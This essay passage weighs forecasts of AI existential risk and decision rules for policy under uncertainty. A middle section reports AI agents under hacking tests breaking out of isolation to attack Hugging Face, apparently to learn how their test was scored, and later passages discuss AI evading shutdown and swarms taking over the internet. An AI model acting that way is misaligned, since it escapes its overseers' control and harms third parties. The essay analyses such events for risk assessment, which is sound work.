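People's forecasts of their own reactions are also unstable. Participants considered how they would respond if, by 2030, AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than if the deaths didn't happen. Perhaps people had realised that early disasters might provoke a strong response. Individual answers after the longer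 period ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median is a poor guide to how any one participant would react.

The worried group's behaviour is another reason for caution. Its members often said that particular AI policies wouldn't affect their forecasts much, yet some lowered their forecasts substantially during those same two months because governments had started to take notice.

### Disagreement that 2030 can't settle

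The groups were much closer over the next thousand years than over the rest of this century. They gave probabilities for a set of bad outcomes caused by AI, namely extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 on a 10-point scale:

| When the bad outcome happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
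| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The worried group thought that the danger, if it came at all, would probably come soon, while the sceptics spread the risk over centuries. The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than their total because each row is a separate median.

Sceptics and worried participants both expected powerful AI to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, with the worried group expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI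 widely.

The two groups still disagreed deeply about extinction. The worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.02% among the sceptics. The gap was also wide for an AI-caused event that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, with medians of 32% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics.

We can learn a lot from events before 2030 about how fast AI improves and how companies and governments handle early failures. We can learn much less from them about whether a world that has kept powerful AI under control for 50 years will keep doing so for another 500. Someone who accepts the sceptics' timing could still think the total risk is high, and many of the sceptics described even a 1% risk as worryingly large.

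### Finding better questions

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried another way of finding useful evidence. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely, sometimes assuming an earlier event had happened, and that would substantially change their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and shows a revised forecast at the end of each branch.

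The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight skilled forecasters scored for value of information. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

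| Question | Share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 6.3% |
| AI systems in a country take away important freedoms or property from many people | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.7% |
| Developers have to disable an AI after it seeks power | 1.6% |
| Best of the popular questions | 0.28% |

The second question could resolve positively if, for example, AI systems stopped at least 5% of a country's adult citizens from voting in a national election. Superforecasters tended to find such concrete harms most informative, while experts put more weight on whether developers had managed to align advanced AI. This fits the 2023 study, where sceptics wanted to see danger demonstrated and the worried group gave more weight to theory.

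The ranking is rough because only eight people scored the questions. A high score also shows only that forecasters expect to learn from an event, and they may be wrong. But someone who feels stuck at 5% can still use the method. She can write down three or four events that would move her to 2% or 15%, give each a probability, and check that the resulting forecasts, weighted by those probabilities, average to 5%.

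### The Hugging Face breach as evidence

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how AI agents the company was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face in July. METR, which published its own investigation that month, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

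A worried reader might give such a breach a 60% chance if AI is heading for an existential catastrophe and a 30% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 2, because she would expect agents to ignore the limits of a test if developers can't reliably control AI. A sceptic might say 50% and 45%, a ratio of only 1.1, because companies run many hacking tests and some of the barriers around them are bound to fail.

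Anyone choosing these numbers now already knows what happened, so forecasts made before the breach are a useful check. The 2023 study included a closely related question, which was whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it displayed "power-seeking behavior". Qualifying behaviour included autonomous hacking and attempts to get around developers' controls.

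| Forecast in 2023 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that developers would disable such a system by 2030 | 30% | 5% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe if it happened | 30% | 0.20% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe if it didn't | 18% | 0.12% |

If we calculate each group's overall forecast from these medians and compare the odds before and after the event, we get a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for both groups. They disagreed widely about the risk, but their medians imply that they would have treated this evidence as equally strong. A ratio of 1.6 would raise their final forecasts from 20% to about 29% and from 0.12% to about 0.19%.

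The breach may not deserve the full 1.6, because it doesn't clearly meet the question's conditions. OpenAI contained the agents, but that isn't necessarily the same as disabling the AI system behind them. The agents were also taking part in a hacking test, so a sceptic could say they did the assigned kind of work on the wrong target. And someone who searches dozens of old questions after a dramatic event will probably find one that roughly fits, so a fair accounting would also include the questions about disasters that haven't happened.

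The breach doesn't settle the question about METR's tests either. To settle it, testers would have to conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test, but people stopped the agents in this case.

In the 2023 forecasts, the worried group thought this kind of event was six times as likely as the sceptics did. A reader who gave the two groups' accounts equal weight, and who accepts that the event has happened, would use Bayes' rule to give 86% weight to the worried group's account and 14% to the sceptics'. Using these weights to average the forecasts each group said it would hold after the event, she would arrive at about 26%, up from 10%.

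That jump is larger than the evidence supports, because it assumes each group's views are either all right or all wrong. The worried group could be right that AI agents would misbehave by 2030 and still be wrong that misbehaviour leads to an existential catastrophe. If the reader thinks being right about the first is only weak evidence of being right about the second, she might use a ratio of 2 instead of 6, which would take her to 20%. If she also doubts that the breach meets the question's conditions, she should move even less.

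A breach could also lead people to strengthen safeguards, so it might be a sign of greater danger while making a later catastrophe less likely. One sceptic in the 2023 study made a similar argument, that people would respond with stronger safeguards if testers found dangerous abilities. Participants in the study mostly seem to have taken everything into account when they answered, including what such an event would reveal about the world and how people would react.

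The best evidence of how forecasters responded would come from asking the same people the same question before and after the attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has already given its "before" answers, in a ninth survey that closed about a month before the attack. When the institute asks again, if the panel has treated the breach as the 2023 groups said they would treat a similar event, its median forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 2% to about 3% for slow progress, and from 10% to about 15% for rapid progress. If the forecasts don't rise, the experts may have already expected a breach like this, or they may see little connection between a failed test and the deaths of 800 million people.

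## Acting on a range of probabilities

Governments and AI companies have to decide what to do while forecasters still disagree. An official deciding how much to spend on preventing an existential catastrophe might hear from one well-informed adviser that the probability is 20% and from another that it is 0.12%. Some critics think she should ignore both numbers.

### The case against using forecasts in policy

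In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that subjective estimates of existential risk from AI are guesses, and so can't justify limiting what other people may do. For example, a ban on openly releasing AI models would hurt the people and companies who benefit from open models, and they could fairly ask for a justification.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure forecasters' skill on rare events, even when the forecasters have good records. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. To be 95% confident that the better forecaster would score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

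Those numbers are so large partly because only one event in a hundred in their example has a true probability below 1%. A test of a few hundred questions, all about rare events, could distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says one in a million. But nobody has that many questions about AI catastrophes, so the objection still holds in practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials interpret the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her estimate was only 15%. The two would use that label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

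Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses and that people's wishes influence them. She thinks the forecasts vary so much because "we are clueless". She also thinks panic over them increases risk, because frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety.

Harford doubts that even an accurate probability would be enough. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether laptops and games consoles would supply it. An official could likewise estimate the probability of catastrophe accurately but prepare for the wrong kind.

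### Why leaving out the number doesn't avoid the judgement

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that governments fund pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability for the next pandemic. But their funding decisions still imply a judgement about that probability. Suppose a $1 billion programme would reduce the losses from a pandemic by $100 billion. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of that pandemic is above 1%. A government that weighs costs against benefits and rejects the programme is acting as if the chance were lower.

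Critics of AI forecasts also make judgements about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not restrict AI development, partly because they expect restrictions to increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. Véliz suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than more worried forecasters.

Declining to give a probability doesn't show that the risk is low. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that when philosophers dismiss AI risk, it's usually unclear whether they are confident that the risk is negligible or would ignore it even if it weren't. An official can answer the first position with evidence about AI, but the second is a view about which risks matter.

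The critics Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander's defense of probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. But they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

That burden seems too one-sided. A government that lets companies build dangerous systems also exposes people to a risk they never accepted. Véliz compares the companies' leaders to bankers in the 2008 financial crisis, because other people bear most of the risk of their decisions. Those people could reasonably ask why their government thought the danger was small enough to allow.

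The objection to using forecasts is much stronger against anyone who quotes a single number as if it settled whether to adopt a costly policy. The objection also applies to treating extinction as an almost infinite loss because all future lives would be prevented. Even a tiny probability of extinction would then make AI risk everyone's top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. A more accurate forecast wouldn't fix the problem, because one in a billion times infinity is still infinite. Comparing costs and benefits requires putting a finite value on the loss.

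### Keeping the whole range

An official with no settled view of the odds might turn down a programme without believing that its costs exceed its benefits. Supporters of imprecise probability think it can be reasonable not to have a settled view. They represent a belief by a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.12% to 20%, rather than a single number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of probabilities to a committee. Each member holds one exact probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. If her range for an existential catastrophe is 0.12% to 20%, she believes it is less likely than heads on a coin toss, but has no view on whether it is more likely than rolling two sixes (2.8%).

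Many people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think blue has less than a one-in-three chance. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue has more than a one-in-three chance. No single probability fits both choices, but a person who distrusts unknown odds could make both.

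*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests another way to separate ignorance from chance. Lohn imagines a die with a star on one side, blanks on two sides and three sides that nobody has seen. He gives rolling a star a Belief of one in six, because one side is known to have a star, and a Plausibility of four in six, because the three unseen sides could have stars too. A forecast of 25% for an AI catastrophe could mean that Belief and Plausibility are both 25%, or that Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7% because the forecaster has almost no evidence either way.

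Lohn therefore wants officials to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong the evidence is against one. Those are useful questions, but his measures are harder to act on. Someone who had never heard of AI would have to give catastrophe a Plausibility of 100%, so officials who relied on that measure would be most alarmed when they knew the least. The result also depends on how analysts combine experts' answers. If two experts say 15% and 20% and neither admits any ignorance, one standard rule gives a Plausibility of 4.2% and another gives 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming.

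### Indecision and ranges that don't narrow

A range of probabilities often doesn't determine what someone should do. If a policy is worthwhile at a probability of 20% but not at 0.12%, a person whose range includes both has no preference about adopting it. Making the policy slightly cheaper may not help, because it may still be worthwhile at some probabilities in the range and not at others.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that this indecision can be irrational. Suppose someone's probability for rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers her a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. He then immediately offers a second bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. She knows in advance that both offers are coming. Each bet looks good at some probabilities in her range and bad at others, so she may turn down both,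 even though taking both would have guaranteed her $5.

A government could make the same mistake. It might reject a safety programme because AI could be harmless and then reject a plan to speed up the use of AI because AI could be dangerous, although carrying out both would have left the country better off in either case.

Several philosophers have replied that the problem is how people use the range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid turning down both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The practical lesson for a government is to consider related policies together instead of one at a time.

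Evidence may also fail to narrow the range. If the range runs from 0% to 100%, no evidence can change it, because someone at exactly 0% or 100% stays there under Bayes' rule. Leaving out the two endpoints doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a coin lands heads 100 times in a row. Someone who began as if they had seen one head and one tail now gives heads a 99% chance on the next toss, while someone who began as if they had seen one head and 999,999 tails gives it 0.01%. If the range includes every starting point of this kind, it will still cover almost everything from 0% to 100% after any number of tosses.

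Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that if a range has to include every probability compatible with the evidence, almost all our beliefs are subject to belief inertia, meaning that new evidence leaves the range unchanged. To learn anything, people have to leave out some extreme starting probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. He concludes that the choice of range is then largely subjective, which removes much of the advantage of using a range instead of a single number.

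Choosing a range involves a lot of judgment. The ends of the 0.12% to 20% range are the two groups' medians, but individual forecasts at the end of the 2023 study ran from 0.0001% to 55%. An official could defend the narrower range as the view of a typical member of each camp, but she couldn't say that the evidence rules out everything outside it.

Evidence can even widen a range. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 10% but disagree, as participants in the 2023 study did, about whether very fast economic growth would be a good or bad sign. If both give such growth a 50% chance, one might move to 15% if it happened and 5% if it didn't, while the other did the reverse. Either way, their shared 10% becomes a range from 5% to 15%. Philosophers call this dilation, and it looks strange in one person but is normal in a group.

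### When the range is enough to decide

An official often needs to know only whether the risk is above or below the point at which a measure becomes worthwhile, so she doesn't always need to narrow the range of probabilities.

Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and p its probability, so the expected loss is p × L. A measure that costs C and cuts the expected loss by a fraction r saves r × p × L. It is therefore worth its cost if

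p > C / (r × L)

Here p must be the risk without the measure, but many forecasts already assume that governments will respond. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of asteroids. If everyone were sure that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake.

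Suppose a measure cuts the expected loss by 10%. The result depends on its cost:

| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile if the risk is above | Sceptics (0.12%) | Worried group (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of L | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| 0.1% of L | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| 3% of L | 30% | Don't act | Don't act |

The two groups' disagreement matters only for the second measure. Both would pay for the first and reject the third, so an official could decide on those two without finding out which group is right.

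If someone values each of the 8 billion people alive today at $1 million and ignores future generations, L is $8,000 trillion. The first measure could then cost $800 billion, while the third would cost $240 trillion, about two years of the world's economic output. Even a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% should be willing to pay up to $960 billion to cut it by a tenth.

This also answers part of Cosmos Institute's complaint that people treat p(doom) as a rough heuristic and then use it in precise calculations. An official deciding on the first measure only needs to know whether the risk is above 0.1%, not whether it is 1% or 15%.

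But the method still involves guesswork, because she has to estimate r. If the first measure cut the expected loss by 8% instead of 10%, it would be worthwhile only at probabilities above 0.125%, which is higher than the median sceptic's estimate. The second measure would be worthwhile for the worried group if it cut the loss by just 0.5%, but for the sceptics it would have to cut the loss by 83%. Two people who disagree about a policy may therefore disagree mainly about whether it would work.

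### Rules for choosing within the range

When the two groups disagree about a measure, the official needs another rule. One option is to pool the forecasts and act on the result. At the equally weighted average of 10%, she would pay up to 1% of L, which is enough to cover the second measure. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, which lowers the limit to 0.17% of L but still covers the second measure. Pooling gives a definite answer, but how much she would pay depends heavily on the formula.

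Planners who don't trust any weights often look at the worst case. If the official does this, she judges each option by the probability in the range that makes it look worst, which here is 20%. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 20% of L. A measure that cuts this loss by a tenth leaves 18% of L plus the cost of the measure, so she would pay up to 2% of L for it.

In effect, the most worried forecaster sets the limit. If the range ran up to 55%, the limit would rise from 2% to 5.5%, even if only one person had given that forecast. The rule can also make the decision depend on a disaster that nobody can do much about. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out that a planner who minimises the worst possible cost will choose whatever is least bad in a disaster, even if the choice barely changes how bad the disaster is.

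Looking at the worst case also doesn't always lead to caution. Suppose nobody knows whether the measure would cut the expected loss by 25% or raise it by 5%. In the worst case it raises the loss, so an official who judges by the worst case should do nothing. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a policy choice in which this rule favours keeping the existing policy regardless of the data.

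Another rule, minimax regret, avoids some of these problems. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that people sometimes confuse it with worst-case planning. A worst-case planner looks at the worst result of each option. Someone using minimax regret looks at how far each option could fall short of the best one available in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. A disaster that no option affects doesn't change the choice, because no option would have done better.

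Suppose the official is willing to say nothing at all about p. If catastrophe turned out to be certain, failing to act would leave her worse off by r × L − C. If it turned out to be impossible, acting would have wasted C. She should act if C is the smaller of the two, which means

C < r × L / 2

This formula doesn't include the probability. If r is 10%, she should pay up to 5% of L, so she would buy the third measure, which costs 3%. But neither the worried group nor the sceptics would buy it. By ignoring the forecasts, she has acted as if the risk were 50%, which is higher than either group's median.

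She can avoid this by measuring regret only over the probabilities she takes seriously, as *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) does with a set of probabilities. At 20%, failing to act costs her up to 2% of L minus C. At 0.12%, acting costs her C minus 0.012% of L. The two are equal when C is 1.006% of L, so she should act below that cost. This is the same limit as for the arithmetic mean with equal weights, because both methods use the midpoint of the range:

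| How the official decides | Probability she acts on | Highest cost she would pay if r is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic's forecast | 0.12% | 0.012% of L |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.17% of L |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 10% | 1.0% of L |
| Minimax regret, 0.12% to 20% | 10% | 1.0% of L |
| Worst case, 0.12% to 20% | 20% | 2.0% of L |
| Minimax regret, any probability | 50% | 5.0% of L |

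Elga thinks acting on the midpoint of a range defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too weak to support a probability of exactly 10%, it also seems too weak to support betting as if the probability were exactly 10%. The midpoint also depends entirely on the endpoints, which are the least certain part of the range.

Minimax regret has a stranger problem, which is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the official is again willing to say nothing about p, and is considering the measure that costs 3% of L and cuts the loss by 10%. A colleague then proposes a plan to speed up AI, which would gain 5% of L if AI is safe and lose 10% of L if a catastrophe is coming. Compared with doing nothing, the results are:

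| Option | If AI is safe | If a catastrophe is coming | Largest regret without the plan | Largest regret with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| Take the measure | −3% | +7% | 3% | 8% |
| Speed up AI | +5% | −10% | – | 17% |

Under minimax regret, she should at first take the measure. Once the plan to speed up AI is on the list of options, she should do nothing, even though she has no intention of choosing that plan. Someone could therefore block the measure just by proposing a bad alternative. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) argues that this isn't a good enough reason to dismiss minimax regret, because what matters is how well people fare under a rule, not whether it satisfies an attractive axiom. That is a fair defence when the list of options is fixed, but in politics people choose what goes on it.

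Climate researchers have used the rule while keeping some probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares candidate policies in 100 states of the world. It scores each policy by its expected welfare in each state, then picks the policy whose largest regret across all 100 states is smallest. Someone could do the same for AI by using probabilities within the worried and sceptical accounts, and regret to compare policies across the two.

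None of these rules is clearly right, but the official would pay 0.1% of L for the second measure under every method in the table except relying on the median sceptic's forecast. She doesn't need to decide which rule is best when several reasonable ones agree, but she has good reason to look for a different measure if they disagree, as they would about a measure that costs 0.5% or 1.5% of L.

### Measures that depend less on the prior

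The critics of p(doom) recommend several such measures. Cosmos Institute lists funding a variety of approaches, setting thresholds for observable harms, starting with the cheapest reversible steps, requiring milestones to be met before spending more, and building the capacity to change course. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Better protection against cyberattacks might be one, since it could pay for itself even if there were no AI catastrophe to prevent.

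Policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were zero are easy to justify, but they may do too little. If the risk is 20%, such a policy could leave nearly all the danger in place, and an official who adopted it might still need to decide whether to do more.

Gathering information can help with that decision. Suppose a measure costs 0.5% of L and cuts the expected loss by 10%, and the official thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. Acting now gains 1.5% of L if the worried group is right and loses about 0.49% if the sceptics are, so the average gain is 0.51%. If she could first find out which group was right, she would act only if it was the worried group, and the average gain would rise to 0.75%.

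The difference of 0.24% of L is the most she should pay for the answer. But waiting may make the measure less effective, because companies will have built more dangerous systems in the meantime. If the delay reduced its effect from 10% to less than about 7.6%, she would do better to act at once. No study could tell her for certain which group is right, since even the better questions from 2023 would provide only a small part of the answer.

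Keeping the ability to stop makes waiting safer. A government could give a regulator the legal power to halt a dangerous system, practise doing it, and make sure hospitals and banks could manage without AI for a while. Suppose these preparations cost 0.01% of L and are the only way to keep the 0.5% measure available until the evidence is in. If the evidence proves the worried group right, using the measure will gain 1.5% of L. The preparations are therefore worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance of this is more than 0.7%.

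Someone could abuse a power to stop AI. A government, for example, might use it to shut down systems belonging to a rival or a critical newspaper. Véliz has this kind of danger in mind when she warns about handing over power out of fear. Courts and time limits could reduce the danger, but they would also slow the response.

### Commitments triggered by evidence

People who disagree about what to do now may still agree on what to do if a particular event occurs. In the 2023 study, for example, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1.0% if testers found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. Suppose a measure costs 0.05% of L and cuts the expected loss by 10%, so that it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. The sceptics would reject it today, but they could promise to support it after such a finding. They would see only a 1% chance of having to keep the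 promise, and in that case they would think the measure was worth twice its cost.

The worried group would gain less from this bargain. Its median member gave the finding a 25% chance and put the risk at 23% even if it did not occur. On those figures, waiting for the finding would give only about a quarter of the benefit of acting now, even if the measure worked just as well later. Worried forecasters might still accept if the alternative was no agreement, but they should ask for a trigger that is more likely to occur in a dangerous world.

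A commitment like this works only if people can tell when its conditions are met. The Hugging Face breach, for example, didn't clearly satisfy the wording of the 2023 questions. A company could also avoid triggering the commitment by not running the test, or by disputing the result once a pause became expensive. The agreement should therefore specify the test, require outsiders to run it, and establish who decides whether the system has met the conditions.

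The worried group's main objection is that the evidence may come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that there may be no time left to act once there is concrete evidence of an existential risk. A trigger therefore needs to be something that would probably happen well before a catastrophe, such as a failed attempt to evade shutdown, and the response has to be ready before the trigger occurs.

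### The proposal to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that an AI swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year. The Irish Times reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of his main competitors, backed calls to slow AI development.

The cost of a slowdown is mostly the delay in whatever good AI would do. Suppose a one-year delay means that a million people die whom AI-designed treatments would have saved. If the delay cuts the risk of extinction by 10%, it would save 800 million of today's 8 billion people in a world where extinction was otherwise certain. It is therefore worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 800, or 0.125%. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

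| Deaths caused by a year's delay | Risk needed if the delay cuts it by 10% | Risk needed if the delay cuts it by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| 10 million | 1.25% | 12.5% |

The worried group's 20% is above all four figures, and the sceptics' 0.12% is below them, though only just below the first. Someone who pooled the forecasts at 10% would support the slowdown in every case but the last. Counting future generations would lower all four figures, while counting lost income as well as lost lives would raise them.

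The table assumes that slowing down makes AI safer. A year's delay could cut the risk by 10% if researchers used it to solve safety problems, or by almost nothing if they didn't. If only the more careful companies slowed down, less careful ones might take the lead and the risk could rise. In that case, no probability of catastrophe would justify the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect restrictions on AI development to do more harm than good.

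Véliz raises a different doubt, about who is making the proposal. She warns the public about technology companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk". A company that leads the market might gain from a rule that stops others from catching up. That is a reason to let people outside the companies decide when a slowdown starts and ends, though it isn't evidence that slowing down would be useless.

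A conditional slowdown would avoid some of these drawbacks. Companies could agree to pause for a year if outside testers found that one of their systems could evade shutdown. The pause would probably never happen if the sceptics are right, so patients would get their treatments on time. If the worried group is right, it would come when people most needed it, unless the first system able to evade shutdown did so before anyone had tested it.
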